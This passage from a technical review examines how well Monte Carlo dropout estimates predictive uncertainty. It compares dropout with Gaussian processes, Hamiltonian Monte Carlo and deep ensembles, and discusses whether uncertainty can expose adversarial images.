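Each hᵢ(x)² is convex, because it is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other. The variance is a sum of these terms with positive coefficients, so it is convex too. Between two points, a convex function is never higher than the larger of its values at those points. If the variance is low at two clusters of data, it is therefore low everywhere on the line between them.

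For example, take two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with output weights of 1 and a drop rate of 0.5. The full network computes |x|, and the variance of the output across dropout masks is x². If the training data lie around −1 and 1, the standard deviation is about 1 at the data and zero at x = 0, midway between them.

The proof doesn't involve the loss or the data, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't help. Learning the drop rate doesn't help either, because the masks remain independent. Foong and colleagues proved a similar but weaker limit for networks with an independent Gaussian on every weight. If dropout also acts on the inputs, the variance at the origin can't exceed the highest variance among the points in any set that surrounds it.

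Exact inference avoids this limit because its weights can be correlated. In the earlier example of two weights that add up to 3, each weight is uncertain, but the prediction at (1, 1) is not, because an error in one weight offsets the error in the other. At (2, 0) the errors don't cancel, so the prediction is uncertain. Independent masks can't offset each other, so dropout's spread can be small at the data only if every unit active there contributes little variance.

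A convex variance isn't always wrong, since exact Bayesian linear regression has one. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference gives for a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of training points in two dimensions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process agreed almost perfectly, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. MC dropout was as confident between the clusters as near the data.

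Convexity allows the variance to grow outside the range of the data. Once a rectified linear unit is active, its output grows in proportion to the distance past the point where it activated, and so does its contribution to the standard deviation. This explains why the spread in Gal and Ghahramani's CO₂ experiment kept growing with these units but not with tanh units.

### What deeper networks could do

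Networks with two hidden layers don't have this limit. Foong and colleagues proved that a dropout network with wide enough layers can simultaneously match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This holds for any drop rate between 0 and 1, as long as the inputs aren't dropped.

A simple construction shows how a peak can arise. Let h(x) be the variance we want, and let two units in the second hidden layer both output √h(x). Give them output weights of c and −c. Their contributions cancel on average, but the masks drop them independently, which adds a variance of

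2c² × p/(1−p) × h(x)

At a drop rate of 0.5, setting c = 0.71 gives a variance of h(x). Many copies of another unit, each with a small weight, can supply the mean, because the mask noise averages out over the copies. A very wide first layer keeps the inputs to all these units nearly free of noise.

The theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input, not how predictions at different inputs vary together. It also doesn't show that training finds such a network, and the construction gives a reason to doubt that it does. The cancelling pair never improves the fit, it adds variance at training points where h(x) is above zero, and weight decay penalises both of its weights. The dropout loss always falls as c shrinks, so training should remove the pair. No term in the loss rewards disagreement at inputs outside the training set.

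### What training finds

Foong and colleagues tested trained networks by dividing the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the approximate method's at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. A ratio of 1 means agreement, and a higher ratio means overconfidence. Between the clusters, MC dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small, while at the clusters it was somewhat too large. Adding layers didn't help. They also started training from networks whose mean and variance closely matched a reference whose variance peaked between the clusters, and training removed the peak. This suggests the training objective is at least part of the cause.

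In data with many dimensions, few new inputs lie exactly between training points, so the one-layer theorem may matter less. Foong and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which the model chooses which examples to label next. They used a ship propulsion dataset with 14 input variables and 11,934 examples. Each model started with five labelled examples, then 50 times added the unlabelled example with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the error (RMSE) on held-out data, scaled so that always predicting the mean gives about 1.

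| Method | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen examples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random examples | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, chosen examples | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random examples | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Choosing by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by about two thirds. With dropout, choosing by variance tripled the error for networks with one hidden layer and made little difference for those with more. The dropout networks missed entire clusters because their variance stayed high at clusters they had already sampled heavily. This fits the earlier finding that dropout's spread need not shrink with more data. Images have far more dimensions, and Smith and Gal found regions of image space away from the training data where dropout networks are confident.

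### A test with a gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested MC dropout on the function

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers from a standard Gaussian. Inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training points between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained on 15, 50 and 150 points and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

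The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 rectified linear units, with a drop rate of 0.15 in both layers. The two references were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of tanh units. The Bayesian network's weights were sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

All three methods fitted the function better with more points. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow at the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends. MC dropout's interval had nearly the same width everywhere at all three training set sizes. With 50 points and noise of 0.2, it was wider overall but still didn't widen in the gap.

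In two dimensions, the function had ripples inside a circle, and all the training points lay outside the circle. Djupskås and colleagues chose the number of training points for each method so that the methods fitted the training data about equally well. The Gaussian process needed 500 points, and a dropout network with 124 units per layer needed 10,000. The Gaussian process's variance rose inside the circle. MC dropout's variance was constant across the area, even though its errors inside the circle were large.

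Repeating the one-dimensional experiment with other random seeds changed the dropout network's mean prediction, most of all where data were scarce, but the spread stayed flat. The variance of pooled predictions is the average variance within each network plus the variance between the networks' means. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of differently seeded networks, the differences between the means made the combined spread rise in the gap and beyond the data, much like that of the Bayesian references. The match was even better when they trained the networks without dropout, so the improvement came from the seeds and not from the masks.

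The comparison is limited to small networks with a single drop rate, and its evidence about the shape of the spread is mostly visual. The reference models also differ from the dropout network in more than the inference method. The Bayesian network used tanh units and the Gaussian process assumed a very smooth function, so even exact inference in the dropout network's own model might have given somewhat different intervals from theirs. Foong and colleagues matched the architecture and prior and still found no peak, so the different activation functions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Djupskås and colleagues themselves call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

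### Other results

In Valdenegro-Toro's regression comparison on a noisy sine wave, dropout's spread also looked the same for small and large training sets. In classification, uncertainty did fall with more data, but the measure was predictive entropy, which can fall even if predictions vary as much from mask to mask as before.

Two studies from 2026 reached more favourable conclusions about tuned MC dropout, but neither tested it in a gap in the training data. Amouzou and Lee (2026), in *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions*, simulated measurements at 25,000 random locations on a map and searched over drop rates, weight decay and interval widths. Their best dropout model beat a Bayesian regression in 10 of 12 settings on interval score, which rewards narrow intervals that contain the true value. The dropout model's 95% intervals covered between 95% and 99% of the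 test values.

In this version, the network also learned a noise variance for each location. Intervals based on the dropout spread alone were too narrow. The 5,000 test locations were scattered among 20,000 training locations, so a network can learn the size of its errors from nearby data, which it can't do in a large gap.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) trained a network on 85 simulated crashes of a car bumper and tested it on five more from the same set of designs. With learned drop rates, MC dropout's band of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction contained the true displacement at every time step, while the bands from an ensemble of ten networks were too narrow. Dropout's bands can therefore be wide enough, but they were not always wider when the error was larger. The best-predicted crash had an error of 3.35% and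 a band 14.3 mm wide, while another had an error of 4.86% and a band 12.6 mm wide.

Tuning the drop rate may not change where the spread is high. *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) tried 16 combinations of drop rate and dropout location in a network that predicts stress inside composite materials. Raising the rate increased the spread but hardly changed its pattern across the material. Moving the dropout layers changed the pattern more. In the main comparison, dropout's uncertainty maps were largely inconsistent with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

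The spread does sometimes grow where data is missing. In Gal and Ghahramani's solar irradiance test, it rose in the gaps but remained too small. Their network had five hidden layers and was much larger than the one Djupskås and colleagues used, which may account for some of the difference. *Variational Implicit Processes* (2018) repeated the test with variational dropout, which also underestimated the uncertainty.

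Grogan and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a formula used in simulations of turbulent flow, using data from only one side of a boundary in the input space, and then repeated the experiment with the other side. MC dropout's spread rose outside the training region, roughly in line with its error, but was far too small. Its overall error was about 3,700 times its average standard deviation in one experiment and 40,000 times in the other. For the exact Gaussian process, the same ratios were 1.4 and 5.5.

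The drop rate was only 0.1%, so about 95% of passes through the small network dropped no units at all. A higher rate would have widened the spread, but it is difficult to choose the right rate for a region without data, because one normally sets the width of the spread using validation data and such a region has none.

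## How does dropout compare with networks trained separately?

Networks trained separately disagree with one another more than dropout's subnetworks do, and in most comparisons they give better uncertainty estimates. However, training them takes several times as much computation, and dropout does better in some comparisons. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks that did worse than dropout, but each had some units permanently masked out and was trained on a resampled dataset. The members of a deep ensemble keep all their units and train on all the data.

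### How deep ensembles work

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several networks (often five) from different random weights, each on the full dataset in its own random order, and averaging their predicted probabilities. They also trained the networks on adversarial examples, a step that later studies usually leave out.

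Unlike bagging, the method doesn't resample the data, because neural networks generally do better with more distinct examples, and random starting weights and data order already make the networks differ enough.

For regression, each member outputs a prediction μ and an estimate σ² of the noise variance at that input. The ensemble's variance is then

total variance = average of σ² + variance of μ across members

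The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Leaving out the first term can make prediction intervals too narrow. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues built 80% intervals for songs' release years from only the spread of five networks' predictions, the intervals contained just 20% of the true values.

They also found the ensemble reading of dropout more plausible than the Bayesian one, at least when the drop rate isn't tuned on the training data, for a reason similar to Osband's objection to fixed drop rates. In their view, the two kinds of averaging also have different aims. Bayesian averaging assumes that one weight setting is right and averages over the possibilities only because the data haven't settled which one. An ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which can help even if no single setting is right.

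### Why different starts lead to different networks

The loss of a large network has many separate low regions, called basins, and the starting weights largely determine which one training ends up in. Two solutions share a basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Between independently trained networks, it usually rises sharply. In *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), Lion, Noci and colleagues blended the weights of five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The blends were on average 72 percentage points less accurate than the separate networks. Averaging the same networks' *predictions* raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.4%.

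Distance between weights can be misleading, though, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights without changing the function. One has to compare the networks' predictions to find out whether they compute different functions.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured how often two networks assign different classes to the same test image. They used three convolutional architectures, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90% on CIFAR-10. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, while networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more. Changing only the order of the training data also produced some disagreement, but less than changing the starting weights did.

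Networks that do equally well on familiar images can differ greatly on unfamiliar ones. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five networks that differed only in their random seed. They set each network's detection threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The share of images from outside the training distribution that the networks wrongly accepted ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. An ensemble can use such differences, but they also mean that a comparison with a single dropout network may depend heavily on that network's seed.

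### Masks around one solution

Fort and colleagues also compared independently trained networks with masked versions of a single network. They repeatedly drew a keep probability at random, applied a mask to the trained network and recorded its predictions. On a two-dimensional map that places similar sets of predictions close together, the masked versions stayed near the network they came from, and none landed among the networks trained from a different initialization.

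Since bad networks also disagree a lot, Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy and worked out two reference cases. Let a* be the accuracy of the original network, a that of the other network and C the number of classes. If the other network merely changes some of the original's labels at random,

disagreement = (C−1)(a*−a)/(C·a*−1)

If the two networks make independent errors,

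disagreement = a*(1−a) + a(1−a*) + (1−a*)(1−a)(C−2)/(C−1)

For ten classes and an original accuracy of 90%, these formulas give:

| Accuracy of the other network | Labels changed at random | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 18.9% |
| 85% | 5.6% | 23.3% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 27.8% |

A network can disagree with the original without losing accuracy only if it does more than perturb the original's answers. Masked networks lost accuracy as their disagreement grew. Independently trained networks disagreed more and were also more accurate, although they didn't reach the limit for independent errors. The gap was wider on harder datasets and for more powerful networks.

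This test may be somewhat unfair to dropout. The keep probabilities were random, and the paper mentions training with dropout only for the two smaller networks. Dropout masks do more damage to a network trained without them.

Fort and colleagues also measured how much the predicted probabilities of models trained on CIFAR-10 differed when tested on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs unlike the training images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals mutual information for equally weighted models, was 0.384 for independent networks and between 0.034 and 0.155 for various ways of sampling around one training run. Fort and colleagues gave no value for dropout.

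Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) supplied that missing number in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* They trained ResNet-18 networks with dropout and, separately, as ensembles, repeated everything with five random seeds, and tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, heavily corrupted ones and SVHN. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Detection is the probability that a random SVHN image gets a higher anomaly score than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance.

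| | Plain network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Calibration error, ordinary | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Calibration error, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Disagreement, ordinary | – | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement, corrupted | – | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| Disagreement, SVHN | – | 0.122 | 0.277 |
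| Detection of SVHN | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |

Dropout's disagreement was 59% of the ensemble's on ordinary images, 50% on corrupted images and 44% on SVHN. This share fell as the inputs became less familiar, which is when disagreement matters most. Dropout improved calibration and matched the ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images, but it was no better than the plain network at detecting SVHN.

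### Corrupted images and shuffled categories

Zamyatin and colleagues followed the protocol of an influential benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The benchmark used 16 types of image corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. The ensembles had ten members, and dropout averaged over 128 masks. Ovadia and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence by dividing all its logits by one number chosen on validation data.

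They scored predictions by calibration error and by the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Lower is better for both. The table gives the median of each score over all corrupted versions of each test set. For calibration error, it also gives the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| | Plain | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
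|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Brier score, median | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10: calibration error, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10: calibration error, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet: Brier score, median | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet: calibration error, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet: calibration error, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

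On CIFAR-10, dropout's median calibration was as good as the ensemble's, but the ensemble was better calibrated under harsher corruption. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, dropout had better calibration than the plain network but a worse Brier score, which suggests that the masks reduced accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the other datasets but not on ImageNet, so a different drop rate might have helped.

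Ensembles also did best at classifying newsgroup posts and bacterial DNA. On 37 million records of whether people clicked on advertisements, the result depended on the amount of shift, which Ovadia and colleagues created by replacing category labels with random ones. Once they had replaced more than about 60% of the labels, dropout's Brier score was better than the ensemble's. Applying dropout only before the last layer worked much worse than applying it throughout, and on corrupted images it was sometimes worse than using no dropout.

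### Comparisons from 2026

In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard. They rate ensembles high for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and MC dropout medium for both. They cite the 2019 benchmark as evidence for dropout's ratings, so the comparison doesn't independently confirm that benchmark's results. They also caution that some of the ensembles' advantage disappears once rival methods are properly calibrated, and that many studies compare an ensemble with a method that had a fraction of the ensemble's training compute.

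*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) provides new evidence from outside image classification. In one test, the researchers predicted Californian house prices after moving the examples with extreme values of two important features from the training set to the test set. With prices scaled to between 0 and 1, this shift raised the error (RMSE) from about 0.10 to 0.18 for the deep ensemble and to 0.54 for dropout.

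| | Epistemic variance, familiar data | Epistemic variance, shifted data | Total variance, shifted data | Squared error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.29 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.03 |

On familiar data, dropout's epistemic variance was about 13 times the ensemble's, which fits the earlier finding that dropout's spread need not narrow with more data. The shift multiplied dropout's variance by about 14 and the ensemble's by several hundred. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore indicated the shift much more clearly, but it overestimated the ensemble's error. The ensemble's total variance was about 13 times its squared error, while dropout's total variance was slightly below its squared error. A few extreme inputs may dominate these averages. The ensemble still had the best log-likelihood. On a second dataset, about diabetes,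 the shift barely changed either method's uncertainty, and their errors were similar.

In Chavare's five test crashes, the ensemble whose bands were too narrow still predicted more accurately than dropout. Its members did not estimate noise, so its band came only from the spread of their ten predictions. The same shortcut had produced intervals far too narrow for song release years. Dropout's bands had no noise estimate either, but they were, if anything, too wide, because they missed the true value less often than the expected rate of about 5%.

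The choice of uncertainty measure can also affect rankings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, took predictions from six kinds of model, including MC dropout and deep ensembles, and summarised each set of predictions in several ways. No way of representing the uncertainty was best under every measure.

### Could one basin be enough?

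If ensembles do well because their members lie in different basins, then methods that stay in one basin, as dropout does, can't match them. Lion and colleagues tested this with members that had separate weights but shared a basin. They trained one network for part of the schedule, then split it into five runs that used the data in different orders. Runs split after an early point in training end in the same basin.

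They then added distillation, which trains a network partly to imitate another network's predicted probabilities. Each branch imitated one member of an ordinary deep ensemble while staying in the shared basin. The table shows accuracies on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks.

| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
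| Different basins | 55.4% | 62.9% | 7.5 points |
| One basin | 55.8% | 59.8% | 4.0 points |
| One basin, with distillation | 58.7% | 62.6% | 3.9 points |
| Different basins, with distillation | 58.7% | 63.3% | 4.6 points |

With distillation, the one-basin ensemble came within 0.3 points of the ordinary deep ensemble. The table shows that distillation made the individual members better, while the gain from averaging stayed at about four points. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of Lion and colleagues, who concluded that a single basin contains networks diverse enough for a strong ensemble. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the distilled one-basin ensemble reached 42.3%, compared with 44.1% for the deep ensemble.

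The method saves no compute, because one must first train the deep ensemble it imitates. Lion and colleagues meant it as proof that such ensembles exist, and they found no way to build one without using other basins. The ensemble members are also far less constrained than dropout's subnetworks, because each has its own weights and continues training after the split.

### Could one larger network be enough?

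A single network with as many weights as a five-network ensemble might do just as well as the ensemble. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved this for random-feature regressors, whose hidden weights keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. If each model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly and has no weight penalty, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of weights.

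In an ordinary network the hidden weights learn too, and the theorem doesn't cover what that adds to the differences between members. To check whether size alone explained their results, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. Neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium to strong corruption. However, doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the number of weights in a convolutional network, and their ensembles had ten times as many weights as a single network, so the test didn't match the ensembles' size.

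### Cost

An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs and five times the memory of a single network, while MC dropout stores only one set of weights. In Chavare's study, training the dropout network took 2.6 hours on an older graphics processor, while training the ten ensemble members took about ten hours on a much faster one.

Dropout has no computational advantage at prediction time. With 128 masks, it needs almost 13 times as many runs as a ten-member ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond about five masks or five networks, so fewer are often enough. With five of each, both methods need the same number of runs to make a prediction, and they differ only in training and memory.

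### Designs in between

Some designs are meant to give more diversity than dropout without training several full networks. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) replaces dropout's constantly redrawn random masks with a small fixed set, which the network uses in both training and prediction. The designer chooses the number of masks, how many units each keeps and how much they overlap. The method approximates MC dropout when there are many masks and behaves like an ensemble when the masks don't overlap.

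Suppose every hidden layer has eight units. Two masks that keep opposite halves of the units create networks with no hidden units in common, so training one doesn't interfere with training the other, but each has only four units per layer. If the masks keep six units each, the networks are larger but must share at least four units per layer. Reducing the overlap therefore requires smaller masked networks or a wider original network. The paper reports uncertainty estimates on a par with deep ensembles while using far fewer resources, but Gillis and Trappenberg rate the method "medium", the same as MC dropout.

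BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, shares more of the weights between members. All members use the same weight matrix W, but each has two small vectors of its own, r and s, and multiplies the entry of W in row i and column j by rᵢsⱼ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1 million shared weights plus 8,000 for the vectors. It can also compute all the members' predictions in one batch.

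Zamyatin and colleagues found that these small vectors created almost no diversity. Disagreement between members was 0.002 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.010 on SVHN, compared with 0.022 and 0.122 for dropout. The ensemble's accuracy and calibration were close to those of a plain network. In a smaller MNIST network with four members, the members' weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction and their predictions hardly ever differed.

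Blørstad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for tabular data and time series, where BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles and clearly outperformed MC dropout. On the shifted house prices, BatchEnsemble's error rose only to 0.18, like the deep ensemble's. Its epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073, a smaller increase than the deep ensemble's, but its members clearly came to disagree. Data type and scale may each explain part of the conflict. Wen and colleagues had reported good results on images using larger networks than Zamyatin and colleagues and training them for over three times as long, but didn't measure how much the members differed.

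## Why would uncertainty be expected to expose adversarial inputs?

The reason to expect uncertainty to expose adversarial examples is geometric. Smith and Gal started from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, where the model extrapolates without data to constrain it. (A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room.) The full argument runs as follows:

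1. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images.
2. Adversarial examples lie outside that region.
3. A good posterior is uncertain outside it.
4. Dropout approximates such a posterior.
5. Disagreement between dropout masks should therefore be high on adversarial examples.

The evidence so far weakens the step about dropout, because dropout's distribution can be far from the posterior and its spread often doesn't increase with distance from the data. If the earlier steps fail, even exact Bayesian inference won't expose an attack.

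### The thin region

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many dimensions natural images occupy, using the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional set, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as rᵈ, so those distances give an estimate of d.

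Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 numbers each. On artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, the method correctly gave about ten. It can't show that natural images form a smooth surface, an idea they call controversial, but the claim that natural images fill very little of the space of possible images seems well supported.

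### Do adversarial examples leave it?

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) adopts the working assumption that adversarial changes push an image off the manifold. Moving along the manifold can change what the image shows, so a change that fools the network but leaves the content alone must move the image off it. The number of dimensions gives a weaker reason. If CIFAR-10 images vary in about 20 dimensions, a small random change to one of them is almost entirely off the manifold, with an average of only 20/3,072, or 0.7%, of its squared length along the surface. This is weaker because an attack doesn't choose its direction at random.

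Later work partly supports this hypothesis. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial examples leave the manifold, and classed those on it as ordinary generalisation errors. The hypothesis is very hard to test on natural photographs, as *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out, because it is difficult to decide whether a given image is on the manifold.

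Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset with a known manifold. It consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. Their network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that could only move along a sphere found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

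This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a small cap of errors is near almost every point. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10, whatever the model.

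*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that, on images, attacks approximately confined to the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it. Adversarial examples can therefore lie on or off the manifold, so even a perfect measure of distance from it would miss some of them.

### Confidence away from the data

Single networks are confident off the data manifold. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random static and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with a probability above 0.9. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of one class. The figure partly reflects the starting points, since static itself varies in every dimension, but it still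 shows that the network is confident about meaningless images throughout the space.

A posterior can do better only if its networks are confident about *different* classes there. Smith and Gal found some of this disagreement in a dropout network trained on MNIST. They morphed one digit into another in two ways. Blending the pixels produced images unlike any real digit, and mutual information peaked in the middle of the blend. Interpolating inside an autoencoder produced plausible, sometimes ambiguous digits, and mutual information stayed roughly constant while predictive entropy rose. Mutual information therefore separated unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones in this experiment.

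### Two sufficient conditions

The same two researchers then asked what a model would need to be immune. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it. The input must either be far from the training data or be a small change to another confidently classified input that switches the predicted class. Their theorem covers two classes, assumes that no training example is ambiguous, and has two conditions:

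- The model is invariant to every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as a small shift of the image. Every network in the posterior gives probability 1 to the correct label of each training example and of all its transformed copies.
- Mutual information is above H(ε) everywhere outside a set of balls around those examples and copies. H(ε) is the entropy of the prediction (ε, 1−ε), and a prediction counts as confident if it gives one class a probability above 1−ε.

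If ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 0.47 bits. The averaged prediction is a continuous function of the input and gives the correct class a probability of 1 at each training example. Each example is therefore surrounded by a ball in which that probability stays above 0.9, so the model is confident and right there. Outside the balls, mutual information is above 0.47 bits. Predictive entropy is at least as high as mutual information, so neither class can have a probability above 0.9. The model is therefore never confident and wrong, which proves the theorem.

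The second condition can't be met if taken literally. By continuity, the averaged probability at the edge of a ball is still at least 0.9, so the entropy there is at most 0.47 bits, and mutual information can't be higher than that. Using two thresholds solves the problem. The balls end where confidence drops to 0.9, and mutual information outside them must be above 0.29 bits, which limits confidence there to 0.95. Every prediction with confidence above 0.95 is then correct.

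The invariance condition prevents a trivial solution, in which the model is confident only about exact copies of its training examples and rejects everything else. It also prevents errors on the manifold in the case of the concentric spheres, because a rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both perfectly.

Real networks fall well short of these conditions. Nobody can list every transformation that preserves a photograph's label, many photographs are ambiguous, and an ordinary classifier never outputs a probability of exactly 1. Even exact inference isn't enough, because a Gaussian process with an unsuitable covariance function can become uncertain too slowly or not at all. Gal and Smith stress that they did not prove that a model meeting the conditions exists. They think the main practical obstacle is approximate inference, which doesn't raise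 uncertainty fast enough away from the data.

### Near-exact sampling on synthetic digits

To see how close a real network could come, Gal and Smith made a dataset with a known density. They trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional internal space on MNIST, placed a small Gaussian bump at the position of every 0, 1 and 4, and generated 5,000 images from the resulting distribution. When they attacked an ordinary network, the density of the images fell as the images became adversarial. Mutual information from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a near-exact sampling method, correlated strongly with low density.

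They then attacked both networks with the Momentum Iterative Method, which accumulates gradients from step to step. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

| Largest pixel change | Network | Label changed by attack | Label changed by noise | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
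| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack did little more damage to the HMC network than noise did, and the network's entropy was high. The larger attack almost always fooled the ordinary network, which was very confident in its wrong answers. These results fit the theory, but the HMC network was also much more sensitive to plain noise. The attack also used the gradient of only one newly sampled network at each step. Averaging over many samples per step gives a less noisy direction and might have made the attack more effective.

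Dropout did worse than HMC. On the real MNIST digits, its mutual information was correlated with HMC's but had "holes", regions far from the data where HMC's uncertainty was high and dropout's was low. Gal and Smith used these holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. They placed a grid over the autoencoder's latent space, kept the points farthest from the training data where dropout's uncertainty was low, and decoded them into images. The network classified 76% of these meaningless images with a probability above 0.9, though the sample had only 15 images. Combining four dropout networks covered some of the holes, and the share of labels that the Momentum Iterative Method could change fell from 37% to 26% for the smaller of two attack sizes and from 91% to 79% for the larger.

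### Gradients that cancel

Theory also suggests that averaging predictions could itself protect against some attacks, without a detector. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that with unlimited data and infinitely wide networks, averaging over the posterior removes the gradient that these attacks follow.

Suppose all the training inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0, and each network computes

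f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + a·x₂

Every value of a fits the data equally well, so the posterior for a is the same as the prior, say a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A network with a = 2 is easy to attack, because moving x₂ from 0 to 0.5 changes its output by 1. But for each network with slope a there is an equally probable one with slope −a, so the same move leaves the average prediction unchanged. It does raise the uncertainty, because the networks now disagree, and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5.

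The general argument has the same two steps. Networks that fit the whole manifold perfectly can differ only off it, so any exploitable slope points away from it. For each such network, another agrees with it on the manifold and has the opposite slope. Carbone and colleagues assumed a flat prior, under which networks that fit equally well are equally probable.

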